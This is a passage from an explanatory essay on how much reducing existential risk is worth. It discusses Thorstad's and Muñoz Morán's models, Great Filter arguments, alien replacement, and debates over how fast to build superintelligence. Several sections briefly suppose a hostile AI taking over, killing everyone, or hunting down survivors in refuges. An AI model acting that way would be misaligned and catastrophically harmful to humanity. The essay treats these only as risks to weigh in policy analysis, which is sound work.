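|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts two centuries and risk is very low afterwards, the same cut in risk is worth 1,600 times as much as it would be if the danger never ended. The safe future adds little to the value of that cut if the danger lasts fifty centuries, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach it.

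A higher estimate of the risk raises the value of the cut in this model, but only up to a point. If r is the risk per century and N is the number of centuries the danger lasts, r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when r equals 1 ÷ N. For a danger lasting ten centuries, the cut is therefore most valuable at a risk of about 10 per cent a century. At a lower risk there is less to prevent, and at a higher one humanity will probably die out in a later century anyway.

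Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, rebuilt the model with years instead of centuries and let both risk and value change over time. The next table shows the value of cutting the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The unit is one year of today's world, with its 8 billion people.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
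|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
| Gradually falling | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| One time of perils | 0.009 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two times of perils | 0.007 | 147 | 44,100 |

The largest figure is about 100 million times the smallest, although the action is the same in every case. Assumptions about how good the future will be matter at least as much as assumptions about risk.

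If a cut in risk lasts five years, a second dangerous period lowers its value by only about a fifth. If the cut lasts 2,000 years, a second period raises its value by about a fifth, because the protection still works when the danger returns. Muñoz Morán suspects that few real measures would work for more than 50 years.

### When a small chance is enough

These large values matter even if we are not confident that the danger is temporary. Suppose we give a 1 per cent chance to the best case in Thorstad's table and otherwise expect a 20 per cent risk for ever. A 10 per cent cut in risk is then worth about 1.7v on average, seventeen times its value without that chance. If people eventually settled so many worlds that each safe century was worth 10,000 of ours, even a one in a million chance of the best case would add 1.6v.

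Thorstad accepts that a small probability can have this effect, but replies that it also removes much of the value of preventing extinction. Someone who gives the time of perils a one in 100,000 chance has divided that value by 100,000. They may also doubt that the future will be good, or that morality tells us to maximise total value. Each doubt lowers the value further, and eventually fighting malaria may look just as important.

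The result also depends on how safe the safe period would be. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century, but every twentieth century is as dangerous as this one, the 160v in the table falls to about 1.6v. Thorstad thinks that, unless AI changes the situation, this pattern is more plausible than permanent safety, because people will go on inventing dangerous things and choosing reckless leaders.

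Finally, he says that even a small probability needs an argument. Few quantities rise, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever, so without an argument he might give this pattern less than one chance in a million. That seems too low given the arguments from wealth and AI for expecting a fall. Those arguments are incomplete, but it would take great confidence to put their combined chance of being right below one in a million.

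The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined the version of the argument in which trustworthy AI ends the danger, and listed 18 premises the argument might need. They include claims that AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, that the future would be good for animals as well as people, and that creating more happy lives is good. If each premise had a 75 per cent chance of being true given the others, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 0.6 per cent. Rethink Priorities considers a low probability for the whole argument reasonable, but it did not estimate the probability of each premise and accepts that some may be unnecessary.

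Philosophers call it fanatical to let a tiny chance of an enormous reward decide everything. This objection is serious when the chance is one in a billion, since we could then end up acting on almost any wild promise. It is much weaker when the chance is 0.6 per cent, because people sensibly insure their houses against less likely disasters.

### Reasons that need no distant future

The estimated cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction can depend heavily on how many people would live in future centuries. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without extinction, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for another million years. Under one of their three estimates of the risk, the programme would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved.

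Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that other dangers might kill these people anyway, and that spending today is unlikely to keep reducing the risk for 10,000 centuries. If the total risk is 20 per cent a century and the programme reduces it only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. If the total risk is 1 per cent a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

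He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's claim that, if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk has to be below about two in a million per century. A small effort today can produce the benefit if the risk will soon fall that low without further help, but not if it will stay far above that level. This dispute therefore also depends on whether the danger is temporary.

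Work on existential risk can be worthwhile even if we ignore everyone who isn't yet born. Lowering the chance that everybody dies in the next few years by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If each of these people has about 40 years left, that is 320,000 years of life. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 a year, the reduction would be worth $6.4 billion, or 64 times what Ord estimated the world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020.

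Disasters short of extinction add to this. The superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period, which implies over 70 million expected deaths. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and his models do little to weaken the case for them.

### If the filter is ahead of us

A late filter would be evidence against most plans to avoid it. Shulman (2012) argues in *Future filter fatalism* that if nearly every civilisation at our stage has failed, many of them probably tried whatever we are about to try. Our adopting a strategy is therefore evidence that it doesn't work.

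Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage and we expect at most one to have got through the Great Filter. If half of them built refuges, refuges can't have worked more than about once in 500,000 attempts. For a strategy to have a 10 per cent chance of working, no more than about ten of the million can have tried it. Knowing about the filter doesn't make us unusual enough, because any civilisation that studied an empty sky could have thought of it. Shulman concludes that we could have found a good strategy only through some bizarre fluke.

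A late filter would justify low expectations but not giving up. Shulman accepts that a strategy could improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail. We also don't know that the filter is late. If we think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is, and assume that nothing would help in that case, our efforts are still worth half as much as if we knew the filter was behind us. Halving their value would change few priorities.

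A late filter could change which dangers we worry about. Alexander (2014) argues in *Don't fear the Filter* that nuclear war, global warming and hostile AI are all poor candidates for the filter. If he is right, anyone who thinks a late filter is 10 per cent likely must accept a nearly 10 per cent chance that something else will stop us. That is far higher than Ord's estimate of 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. Part of that chance comes from harmless causes, such as a universal preference for staying at home, but the rest is a reason to look for dangers that even careful civilisations would miss.

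None of this is a reason to worry less about AI, because AI takeovers could be common without being the filter.

### If nobody would replace us

Parfit thought that humanity's survival mattered more if the universe contained no other intelligent beings, because nobody else could build a great civilisation in our place. Conversely, Rethink Priorities points out that aliens with similar values might settle the space our descendants would have used. Let V be the value of our long-term future, s the share of it that others would replace, and w the value of what they would do with it compared with what we would do. Our extinction then loses

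V × (1 − s × w)

If others would fill 80 per cent of the space (s = 0.8) and use it half as well as we would (w = 0.5), the loss is 60 per cent of V. If we are alone, s is zero and the loss is all of V. If other civilisations would fill the space with suffering, w is negative and the loss is greater than V.

The view that the improbable steps are behind us therefore makes our survival more important, at least if they are so improbable that nobody else has taken them. We can't infer from it how likely we are to survive. Under the self-indication assumption, others probably exist, and in Finnveden's calculation they would already hold about 95 per cent of the space our descendants could reach when our descendants got there. That would reduce what we stand to gain by a factor of about twenty, a small change next to the factor of 100 million in Muñoz Morán's results.

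Replacement would not help the people who died in a catastrophe. The formula leaves out their lives and what many people would miss most about humanity, such as its languages, music and religions.

### AI, other weapons and refuges

Ord puts the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters both put the extinction risk from AI at about five times that from nuclear war. On their figures, someone who only wants to prevent extinction should choose work on nuclear weapons if the same money would cut the nuclear risk by more than about five times the proportion by which it would cut the AI risk. On Ord's figures, it would have to be more than a hundred times that proportion.

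People who care mainly about those alive today should give more weight to nuclear war and pandemics, since both could kill hundreds of millions without coming close to causing extinction. People who care mainly about the distant future have another reason to prioritise AI, because trustworthy AI might end the other dangers too. In Thorstad's model, ending a time of perils one century sooner is worth as much as eliminating one century's risk, or ten times as much as cutting that risk by 10 per cent, but nobody knows how much harder it would be than making the 10 per cent cut.

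The possibility that AI would replace us strengthens the case for working on AI risk. If a disease wiped us out, other civilisations could still use the space we left, but a hostile AI might take it from them. This matters only if such civilisations exist, and differences in how well money reduces each risk could easily outweigh it.

Refuges raise a similar conflict between present and future people. Extinction requires a disaster and then a failure to recover from it. About one disaster in nine would lead to extinction on the superforecasters' figures, and nearly one in three on the experts'. Halving the chance that survivors die out would reduce the risk of extinction as much as halving the number of disasters. But preventing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity saves 800 million people, while a refuge might save a few thousand. The case for refuges therefore depends almost entirely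 on the descendants of the people they save.

Those descendants might also have to go through the dangerous period again. Refuges and stored knowledge are therefore most valuable if that period is short, and they would be little use against a hostile AI that could search for survivors. This reasoning does not depend on whether other civilisations exist.

### How fast to build AI

Some people want to stop AI development before it produces superintelligence. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, call for an international ban with no time limit. In January 2026, Amodei opposed stopping AI development or even slowing it substantially. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who takes a whole day to say hello.

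By September he was calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

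Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues against long delays. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that curing ageing would give them 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately increases their life expectancy compared with never building it when

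(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

When waiting is also possible, the limits are much lower. It is worth waiting as long as another year of safety work lowers the AI risk by more than the chance of dying, or of suffering some other catastrophe, during that year. Suppose the AI risk is now 10 per cent and safety work reduces it by about a tenth of its value each year. Suppose also that successful AI would end the other dangers. The best time to launch depends on whom the decision is for:

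| What the decision is meant to protect | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lifespan of people alive now | 2.5% | about 19% | None |
| Humanity's survival, with other risks at 20% a century | 0.22% | about 2% | About 15 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other risks at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | about 1% | Over 20 years |

In this example, people who want a long life should launch AI at once, while those who want humanity to survive should wait a decade or more. These two groups differ more than the last two rows do, even though the other risks are about twice as high in one of those rows as in the other. A delay is useful only if people use it to make AI safer. If safety work reduced the risk by only half a per cent of its value each year, nobody in the table should wait.

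Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after companies have built a very capable system but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Clark, who works at Anthropic, also describes a pause at the very end as possibly sensible but risky.

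In another of Bostrom's models, a company tests a system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This works better than a delay fixed in advance. Outside evaluators could help in the same way if companies act on their findings. The models assume that one decision-maker controls the launch, but a company that paused alone would gain little safety if its rivals carried on, which is why coordination matters so much in Amodei's proposal.

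In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper and objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish. He also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

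Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is best read as an account of what people alive today stand to gain and lose, which any policy on AI has to consider. He doesn't claim to have settled what humanity should do. In his introduction to an online version, he explains that he had also planned to work out how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work that might never get done. When a reader questioned the paper's focus on people alive today, he answered that he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint.

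*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* helps to explain why companies and governments may move too fast. It concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner. Many decision-makers are not young, and older and sicker people have the most to gain from launching sooner.

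Bostrom deliberately leaves aliens and anthropic reasoning out of his analysis, and the three rows of the table don't use them either. A late filter could change the answer. If something other than AI stopped all but one civilisation in a million over ten centuries, the danger while waiting would be about 1.4 per cent a year. In this example, even someone who cared only about humanity's survival should launch at once. But by Shulman's argument, many of the civilisations that failed would also have thought of launching at once.
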